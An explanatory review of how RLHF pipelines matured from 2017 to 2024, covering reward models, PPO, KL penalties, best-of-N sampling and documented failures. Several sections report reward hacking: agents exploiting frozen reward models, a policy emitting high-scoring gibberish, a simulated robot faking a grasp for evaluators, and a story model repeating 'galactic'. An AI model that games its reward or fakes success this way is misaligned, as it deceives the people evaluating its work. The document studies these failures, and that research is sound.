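# How the practice of RLHF matured between 2017 and 2024: which failures were fixed and which persisted

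## How RLHF works, and what would count as fixing a failure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks where most people can recognize a good result but nobody can write a formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it to modern neural networks by training simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. By 2022, OpenAI was using it to make language models follow instructions.

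A language model needs training such as RLHF because pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. RLHF narrows the gap, but its early developers also encountered failures, including models whose outputs scored well but read badly. Each failure starts in a particular part of the pipeline, and fixing one part can leave the others unchanged.

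### From written examples to a reward model

Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters. They hired 40 contractors, called labelers, to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. This stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. Next, the labelers ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the group trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human answers or rankings, using the reward model's scores in place of the labelers' judgments. In tests, labelers preferred the outputs of the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

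A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. It is trained on comparisons between outputs because people are bad at giving absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that labelers struggled to make consistent fine-grained numerical distinctions, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

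To get from comparisons to a number, nearly everyone assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It ties the probability that a person prefers output A to output B to the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal rewards, the model predicts that labelers will choose each one 50% of the time. With a difference of 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap in points between two players gives the odds of a win. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. With a difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if not. With a difference of 2, the losses are 0.13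 and 2.13, so a wrong prediction adds more to the loss when the model gave it a higher probability.

This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary, and each group chooses its own scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, only shifted theirs, so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. The formula also predicts near-certain agreement when the difference is large enough, but people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. Stiennon and colleagues made no such allowance in their loss.

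### Training the policy

The model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, an action is choosing the next token. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores the whole answer.

If the score were the only signal, training would push the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to rate highly, including text unlike anything the labelers ever compared. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a penalized reward:

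R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, ρ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model), and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05, so an answer that the policy produces a thousand times as often as the reference model did loses 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35 points of reward. Their largest policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended 14 nats from its reference model, which is an average penalty of 0.7 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.7 points between two outputs means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 67% of the time.

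Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty term, which discourages drift but does not forbid it. The term keeps some variety in the answers and holds the policy near the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style-writing tasks, where labelers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

The algorithm that does the training is, in most RLHF up to 2023, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and video games. The policy produces a batch of samples, and the algorithm then takes several passes over that batch, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the rest. Reusing a batch saves computation, but without a brake it can change the policy so much that the batch no longer describes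 it. PPO's brake is a clipped objective:

L = average of min( q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

In this formula, q is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample, A is the advantage (how much better than expected the action was), and ε is a small number, often 0.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, the objective increases as its probability rises to 12%, but no further. If the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 8%, but no further. Because the formula takes a minimum, this limit applies only to changes in the right direction. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the objective still decreases by the full amount, so later steps can undo the error. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, using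 a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. With no clipping or penalty it was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because performance collapsed on one task.

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how far a policy moves. Clipping limits each update relative to the policy just before it, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. Only the KL penalty increases with the policy's total distance from its starting point.

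Estimating each token's advantage is difficult in RLHF because the reward arrives only once, at the end of an answer that may be dozens or hundreds of tokens long. PPO therefore uses another network, the value network, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) worked out how to use such predictions in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Suppose the value network predicts a reward of 0.5 before a certain token and 0.8 after it, and the finished answer receives 1.1. Crediting the token with 0.3, the change in the prediction, gives an estimate with little noise, but it is wrong whenever the value network is wrong. Crediting it with 0.6, the final reward minus the earlier prediction, is right on average but includes the random effects of every later token. A parameter λ blends the two estimates, from 0 (only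 the change in prediction) to 1 (only the final reward). Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95, so their estimates relied mostly on the final reward.

### Why four networks

PPO-based RLHF needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network throughout training. For each batch, the current policy generates new answers, the reference model computes probabilities for them, the reward model scores them, and the value network makes a running prediction of the reward. Only then are the policy and value network updated, while the other two models stay frozen. The next batch starts from the updated policy. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) described these four models as the minimum, and *RPEG* (2026) lists the same four.

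The two networks being trained use most of the memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a figure of 18 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. With two trained and two frozen, four networks of 7 billion parameters each need about 280 gigabytes, 2.2 times as much as supervised fine-tuning. Santacroce and colleagues put the ratio at over three. Engineers found ways to reduce this, for instance by keeping one base model in memory and representing the other networks as small sets of added weights, as in *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024). The memory requirement still gave people a reason to drop parts of the pipeline, whether or not those parts worked.

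### Best-of-N

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, by drawing N answers from the starting model, scoring them, and keeping the one with the highest score. They use this method, called best-of-N sampling, as a product feature, as a source of training data and, in experiments, as a simple form of optimization whose strength they can set exactly.

Its distance from the reference model follows from a short calculation. Rank every answer that the reference model could give from worst to best by reward, and write u for an answer's position on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which is N at the top of the scale and almost nothing at the bottom. The average logarithm of that density is the KL divergence, and the integral, which appears in *Information Theoretic Guarantees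 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), comes out as

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

This gives 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats, so best-of-N changes the output distribution slowly as N grows. Matching the 14 nats that Stiennon and colleagues reached with PPO would take about three million samples per prompt.

For years, papers quoted the formula for the best-of-N policy's KL divergence from the original model as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and gets a reward for 1. However many samples are drawn, the best-of-N policy can do no more than always answer 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without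 limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to give the same answer twice, which is usually true for paragraphs of text but can be far from true for one-word answers.

### Milestones, 2017 to 2024

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues trained robot and game policies from human comparisons, using older algorithms than PPO.
- 2017: Schulman and colleagues published PPO a few weeks later.
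- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues applied reward learning and PPO to a language model, GPT-2.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues produced summaries of Reddit posts that labelers preferred to the human-written ones.
- 2021: OpenAI's WebGPT, a question-answering model with web search, relied on best-of-N.
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues released InstructGPT, and ChatGPT followed in November.
- 2023: Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N outputs.
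- 2023: Direct preference optimization (DPO) offered training on comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop.
- 2024: DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value network.

### Removed, reduced, bypassed or persistent

A failure counts as **removed** if later pipelines from several groups no longer show it under comparable optimization. It counts as **reduced** if it still appears, but later in training or more weakly. It is **bypassed** if builders dropped the component that caused it, and **persistent** otherwise.

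The value network shows why bypassing a failure needs its own category. Stiennon and colleagues used separate parameters for the value network and the policy, because early updates to a shared network could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. If several groups had adopted this repair and stopped seeing the damage, the failure would count as removed. GRPO bypasses the problem because it has no value network. But people don't learn how to train a value network well by using GRPO, so the problem could return for anyone who goes back to PPO.

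"Comparable optimization" is the hardest part of the standard to meet. A policy that has barely moved from its reference model will show few signs of exploiting the reward model, even if the reward model is poor. KL divergence is a better measure of how far a policy has moved than the coefficient β, since each group scales its rewards differently. β can mislead even when the scale is fixed. With the same reward model, Stiennon and colleagues ended at 3.8 nats with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19.0 nats at 0.05, so halving β multiplied the KL divergence by five. Many reports on deployed models leave out the KL divergence.

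That omission is part of a wider problem, because laboratories choose what to publish. Reports on flagship models tend to describe the recipe that worked and seldom mention abandoned runs, and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their methods and defects. A published description of a failure is good evidence that the failure exists. But if a 2023 report does not mention a failure that a 2019 paper described at length, the failure may be gone, the builders may not have looked for it, or they may have seen it and left it out, so the omission is only weak evidence of a fix.

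Even candid reports of RLHF results have limits. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample for labeling. They also acknowledged that they could not afford to spend the same labeler time on written demonstrations for comparison. Their results therefore cannot separate the benefit of RLHF from the benefit of careful human work. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it, since a high rating shows only that the model fits those labelers, including their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues ran a preliminary check with labelers who had produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This check can help show whether the model merely fits individual quirks, but it cannot detect a bias that most people share, such as a preference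 for longer answers.

Outside researchers can have the opposite incentive, because a paper that proposes a remedy looks better if the standard method does badly. Santacroce and colleagues reported that a model trained with ordinary PPO on StackExchange questions and answers kept learning to repeat its answers despite multiple attempts, while one trained with their own memory-saving variant did not. The report is useful, but it comes from one group with one setup, and an expert in PPO settings might have fixed the baseline. Code reproductions and controlled experiments by people who aren't promoting their own method are therefore stronger evidence, although they mostly use smaller models than companies deploy.

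Under these definitions, a failure counts as persistent unless public evidence shows that it was fixed. A laboratory may therefore have solved some of these problems without disclosing it.

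## What the first builders reported going wrong, 2017 to 2019

Three papers from OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI laboratories that worked together on RLHF, document much of what went wrong with the method early on. Each covers a few tasks and training runs, so it can show that a failure happens but not how often.

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and no task needed more than about five hours of human time. For many experiments they replaced the contractors with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. These synthetic labels contain no mistakes, so labeling errors can't explain failures that occur with them.

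*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used up to 6,800 comparisons for each of nine games, again mostly synthetic. Ziegler and colleagues moved to text and had human labelers choose the best of four outputs. They used 5,000 choices per task to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and 60,000 per task to train it to summarize. These papers and their accompanying blog posts describe nine failures.

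### 1. Reward models trained only on early behavior

Christiano and colleagues normally gathered comparisons throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they ran a version in which they gathered all the comparisons, which were synthetic, at the start. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

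They attributed this to a change in the data distribution during training. An agent's skill determines which situations it gets into, and an untrained Pong player misses most balls. Comparisons between its clips can teach a reward model that losing a point is bad, but they contain few examples of winning one. Once the agent can return the ball reliably, it spends its time in rallies that the comparisons barely cover, so the reward model has to extrapolate. DeepMind added in *Learning through human feedback* that the resulting reward estimates can be too high, which draws the agent toward strange behavior. The group observed the volleys directly but did not test the explanation separately, although the synthetic labels do rule out human error.

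Christiano and colleagues responded by continuing to collect labels during training, at a falling rate. In the Atari experiments, 500 comparisons showed the untrained agent's behavior, and the rest were collected as the agent improved. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new behavior had enough influence on it. The schedule was harder to keep with human labelers. Contractors worked at uneven rates, and the researchers suspected that this concentrated the labels in narrow parts of a game.

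### 2. Agents that never reached anything worth comparing

Continued labeling doesn't help if every clip shows an agent failing to progress. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games where points are rare. They therefore added demonstrations recorded by an expert player and trained the agent to imitate them before the comparisons began. In some runs they also created extra labels automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

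With both additions, the agent scored about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,640 for the same algorithm trained on the true score. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They did not help in Enduro, a racing game in which the expert played rather poorly and imitation held the agent back.

Ziegler and colleagues largely avoided this problem because GPT-2 could already write passable sentences, which gave labelers something to compare from the start.

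### 3. Frozen reward models that new agents exploited

To test whether a reward model from a successful run would make training easier for the next agent, Ibarz and colleagues froze their best reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed.

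In ordinary runs, the predicted reward also sometimes rose while the score fell, but the agents recovered. When an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips sent for labeling, and labelers marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when feedback was frozen. They attributed some of it to timing, since the learned reward tracked the true one well over 1,000 steps but only coarsely over 25. An agent could therefore collect reward for events that the model placed slightly too early or too late.

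Unlike the Pong reward model, the reward models in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) were trained on labels from the whole of a run. McKinney and colleagues found that too much good behavior in the data may also cause trouble. Using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they held the number of comparisons constant and varied the agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training produced better runners during reward learning, but new agents trained on the resulting frozen rewards did worse, so a good agent is not proof of a good reward model. In the 8-million-step data, the vast majority of clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues hypothesized that the reward model had seen too few examples of the stages between bad and good running to guide a new agent. This explanation remains tentative because they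 did not see the same trend in much simpler environments.

Later work has made some rewards more durable. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained with repaired reward functions reached near-optimal performance in three simulated environments, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, much longer training made the policy worse.

For language models, the failure is still easy to produce. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write stories that a fixed reward model scored highly. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The group then had another language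 model look for exploits during training and write penalties for them, which raised the final benchmark score to 60.5. In a separate experiment on clinical counseling, retraining the reward model on the exploits they had found did not prevent further exploitation. Baldo and colleagues were promoting their own method and used benchmarks as a stand-in for quality, but Ibarz and colleagues saw the same pattern in Atari.

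### 4. Gibberish with a high score

Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty to show what it prevents. The reward in this experiment came from a mock labeler, a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Without the penalty, the policy continued very different story openings with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such outputs a mean score of about +8.0, equivalent to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive.

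The classifier was trained on reviews that people wrote, so it had not learned to give low scores to a meaningless string of cheerful words. The KL penalty discourages such text. Suppose the reference model gives each of 24 tokens in a continuation a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the policy produces them with near certainty. The logarithm of the probability ratio is 24 × 9.2, or about 221. Even with β at 0.1, the penalty is 22 points, far more than the 8-point reward for the gibberish.

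Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its outputs varied. The policy then produced varied gibberish with about the same score, because the bonus did not keep its outputs close to English. The demonstration used only the mock labeler, so it does not measure how quickly a reward model trained on human choices would fail in the same way.

### 5. Labelers who rewarded something other than the task

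A reward model can fit its labels perfectly and still reward the wrong behavior. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators were judging a flat image and could not tell how far away the hand was. The developers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

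In Atari games, the labelers could see what was happening, but their preferences didn't always match the game score. Ibarz and colleagues found that labelers penalized deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, labelers valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Labelers also favored clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, which created what the group called "reward pits", where agents repeated fruitless movements.

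Careless labeling errors explain only part of this. The human labelers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at those rates to synthetic labels, performance fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge but changed little in most other games. The systematic preference for hitting the ball therefore explains the results in Pong and Breakout better than random error does, although the group had only one run per setting with human labels.

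Labelers sometimes helped by departing from the official score. Christiano and colleagues told labelers to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and the robot learned faster than it did from synthetic labels. In Enduro, labelers gave credit for getting closer to other cars. The resulting agent outperformed one trained on the official score, because that agent had trouble discovering by chance how to pass other cars.

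### 6. Summarizers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The models' design did not favor copying, yet the trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary 55% of the time on TL;DR and 60% on CNN/Daily Mail.

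Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from the model trained with human feedback and found 26 accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail. The original GPT-2 had 6 accurate summaries on each. A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries had 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

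Labelers preferred copied summaries to human-written ones, although the researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so accuracy does not explain the preference. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) suggested that labelers in a hurry followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it", since copying is quick to check. This is a conjecture, because nobody measured how the labelers chose. Poor reference summaries may also have contributed. One Reddit author had summarized a long post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeler could reasonably prefer a copied sentence to that. But this explanation is less convincing for the news articles.

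On TL;DR, the models copied the opening words of a post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time if it began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped the greetings, so this selectivity need not have come from the reward model.

Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead reduced copying to 6% on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. However, only 11 of the 30 summaries checked for TL;DR and 20 of the 30 for CNN/Daily Mail were accurate. Labelers also preferred the copying model 80% and 74% of the time, respectively, so their feedback still rewarded copying.

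### 7. Continuous collection that weakened quality control

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the policy trained, to keep the reward model up to date. In summarization, labelers preferred the model trained this way to one trained on 60,000 labels collected in advance, by 64% to 36% on TL;DR and 65% to 35% on CNN/Daily Mail. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR.) In the style tasks, continuous collection made almost no difference. The researchers could not do many repeated runs and cautioned that some of the gap in summarization might be noise.

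The system retrained its reward model 19 times during a run and typically needed labels within about 30 minutes. The labeling company, Scale AI, screened its freelancers by mixing in test questions on which trusted labelers had agreed. By the time it identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. The test questions used outputs from the original GPT-2. As training changed the policy, its outputs stopped resembling those in the test questions, so an attentive freelancer could have learned to recognize a test. The researchers did not report whether anyone did. Honest mistakes were also hard to spot, since even the researchers often disagreed about which summary was best.

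Debugging was hard because a fault in labeling, reward modeling or policy training could break all three. The team often had to switch back to offline mode to find the fault. They concluded that data quality was the main limit on their results and that continuous collection had lowered that quality. This was a judgment, since they did not repeat the experiment with better labels.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed collecting labels in batches instead of continuously during training. Developers would label a batch of outputs, train a reward model on it, freeze that model while the policy trains, and then label outputs from the new policy. This leaves much more time to check the labels. But the Atari agents found loopholes when their reward model was frozen, and the same could happen within each round. The risk grows the further the policy moves before the next batch.

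### 8. Policy and reward model in one network

The policy and the reward model both started as GPT-2, so Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine them in a single network with two kinds of output. This would have saved computation. They also hoped that a reward model that improved along with the policy would be harder to exploit.

Several attempts to share parameters between the reward model and the policy failed, and the researchers blamed an imbalance in the data. The reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy trained on 2 million samples. Because the policy's training kept changing the shared parameters, the reward model needed many passes over its labels to stay accurate, and it overfitted, learning the particular examples instead of the general preference. When the two used separate networks, the reward model needed only one pass.

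Ibarz and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, or copying them from the policy to the reward model, destabilized training in Atari. The failure appeared with two kinds of data and two reinforcement learning algorithms. Neither group published measurements of it, so the data imbalance is a plausible but unestablished cause.

### 9. A bug that produced fluent, maximally bad text

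Small coding errors can do great damage in reinforcement learning. Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the score in Atari games so that the agent could not read its reward from the screen. When the blanked area differed slightly between the demonstrations and live play, the agent's score fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations, a failure that is at least easy to notice.

Ziegler and colleagues reported a stranger failure. While reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward in the task of writing cheerful text. They noted that a flipped reward normally leads to gibberish, but this bug flipped the KL penalty too. They did not print the faulty code, but the formula for the penalized reward suggests how the two errors combined. Normally the policy maximizes r − β log(π/ρ). Flipping the sign of the whole expression gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which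 rewards the policy for moving away from natural language. Flipping the penalty as well gives −r − β log(π/ρ), so the policy minimizes the reward while still writing fluent English.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) reports that a bug flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the policy to produce the text labelers would rate lowest. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, even if its tone was positive, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The KL penalty, which was meant to prevent gibberish, kept this text readable.

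The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production. This only works if labelers see the outputs during training. With batched collection, labelers don't see the outputs until the policy has finished a round, so developers who switch to it need another way to catch a run that has gone wrong.

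## What laboratories changed in their pipelines, 2020 to 2024

### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had proposed, and trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They trained the first on about 10,800 comparisons and the fourth on about 65,000. Using a frozen reward model was still risky, however. When the researchers deliberately optimized policies too far against one of these models, the summaries got worse.

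Anthropic used much shorter rounds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data. So they put their best policies into a chat interface, where crowdworkers picked the better of two replies at each turn. About once a week, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so they ran several versions at once to keep the data diverse. They collected 22,000 comparisons this way in about five weeks.

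Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to earlier ones, but the newer assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer test, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with 44,000 comparisons each, changing only where the compared outputs came from. One policy used only outputs from the starting model, while the other drew equally on the starting model, best-of-N sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

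Few laboratory reports offer evidence this good. The test shows that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons between mediocre ones. It covered only helpfulness, and it doesn't show how much the weekly updates added, because best-of-N outputs may account for part of the gain.

Even with fresh data, the reward model's predictions did not match crowdworkers' ratings of the weekly policies. The labels also became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of comparisons between the starting model's outputs but on only 67% of those from the weekly policies.

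### The starting point and the value network

Ziegler and colleagues had found that their summarizers copied much less when reinforcement learning began from a supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues made such a model their standard starting point.

Reinforcement learning no longer pushed policies into wholesale copying. Copying was measured as the share of a summary's two-token sequences that appeared in the same order in the post. For models with 6.7 billion parameters, the share was 61% after pretraining, 49% after supervised fine-tuning and 46% after RLHF. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, RLHF raised it slightly, from 49% to 53%.

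The group had moved to larger models, better-trained labelers, batched data collection and more carefully filtered posts all at once since the 2019 experiments, so the report can't show which change achieved this. The group also avoided training on news articles, because copying the opening sentences works so well there. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave the first three sentences of an article 6.2 and the reference summary 5.5.

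To check whether that was a labeling error, the researchers examined 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, labelers had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. The reference summary left out a key point in 13 of those 20 cases and contained information not in the article in 10. Some of the preference for copying that Ziegler and colleagues saw in news summaries may therefore have been sound judgment about poor references rather than haste.

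Stiennon and colleagues also separated the value network from the policy and initialized it as a copy of the reward model, which could already score a finished summary. They tested the separation with an ablation, which removes or changes one component to see what it contributes. The policy with a separate value network reached a clearly higher reward than the one that shared parameters with its value network.

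The published curves track only the reward model's score, so they show that separation helped the optimization but don't show whether people preferred the results. No experiment tested how much the initialization contributed. Separation also required more memory, and the reinforcement learning already took a lot of computation. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of 320 graphics processors running for a day.

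The recipe as a whole worked well. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

### Reward models that overfitted or became unstable

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt to get more comparisons out of each labeling task. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When the group shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each of the nine answers appears in eight pairs, so the model effectively trained on the same text eight times.

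Ouyang and colleagues reduced overfitting in the reward model by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training example and averaging their losses, so that the whole ranking contributes to one update. This also saves computation because the model scores each answer only once. They reported much better accuracy on held-out comparisons but published no figures for the two versions. A second pass over the data still caused overfitting and made the reward model noticeably worse.

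Stiennon and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy depended on the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer, so they trained three to ten versions of each model and kept the best.

The size of the reward model caused another problem. Ouyang and colleagues tried one with 175 billion parameters, as large as their largest policy. It could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable. That made it a poor starting point for the value network, which they initialized from the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. It would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. They bypassed the instability, in the terms set out earlier, by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. In preliminary experiments, the smaller model produced equally strong policies.

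Small reward models also have drawbacks. Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, once against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. The policies trained against smaller reward models eventually did poorly, at least according to the largest reward model. This suggests that smaller reward models, which save computation, are easier to exploit. The result doesn't contradict the finding at OpenAI, since many of Anthropic's reward models were far smaller than 6 billion parameters.

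Later changes concerned the loss itself. Labelers often record how strongly they prefer an answer, and the standard loss ignores this. Bai and colleagues threw out comparisons marked with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, a report on Meta's language models, used the strength of the preference by adding a margin m:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − m)

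Here A is the answer the labeler preferred, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and m is larger when the preference is stronger. A difference of 1 between the rewards gives a loss of 0.31 without a margin, but with a margin of 1 the difference has to reach 2 to give the same loss. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly unequal answers further apart. As a result, the gap between two scores no longer translates directly into the probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

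### Skills lost during RLHF

PPO made GPT-3 better at following instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues saw its scores fall on reading comprehension, translation and other tasks. They called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give developers a reason to prefer models without this training.

Their remedy was to mix pretraining into the reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy also trained on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the full objective became

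objective = average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] + γ × average of log π(x)

where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ, which they set to 27.8, controls how much this text counts. They used eight pretraining passages for every answer that the policy generated. The table gives their results for models with 175 billion parameters, with and without a few solved examples in the prompt. SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and a higher score is better throughout.

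| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD v2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

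Adding pretraining text recovered most of the performance lost during PPO when prompts included examples, but DROP scores hardly recovered without them. The supervised model had lost almost as much on that test, which suggests that much of the damage there came from imitating labelers' answers, before any reinforcement learning. The comparison is inexact because the PPO runs started from a different supervised model, which had trained for fewer passes and on some pretraining text.

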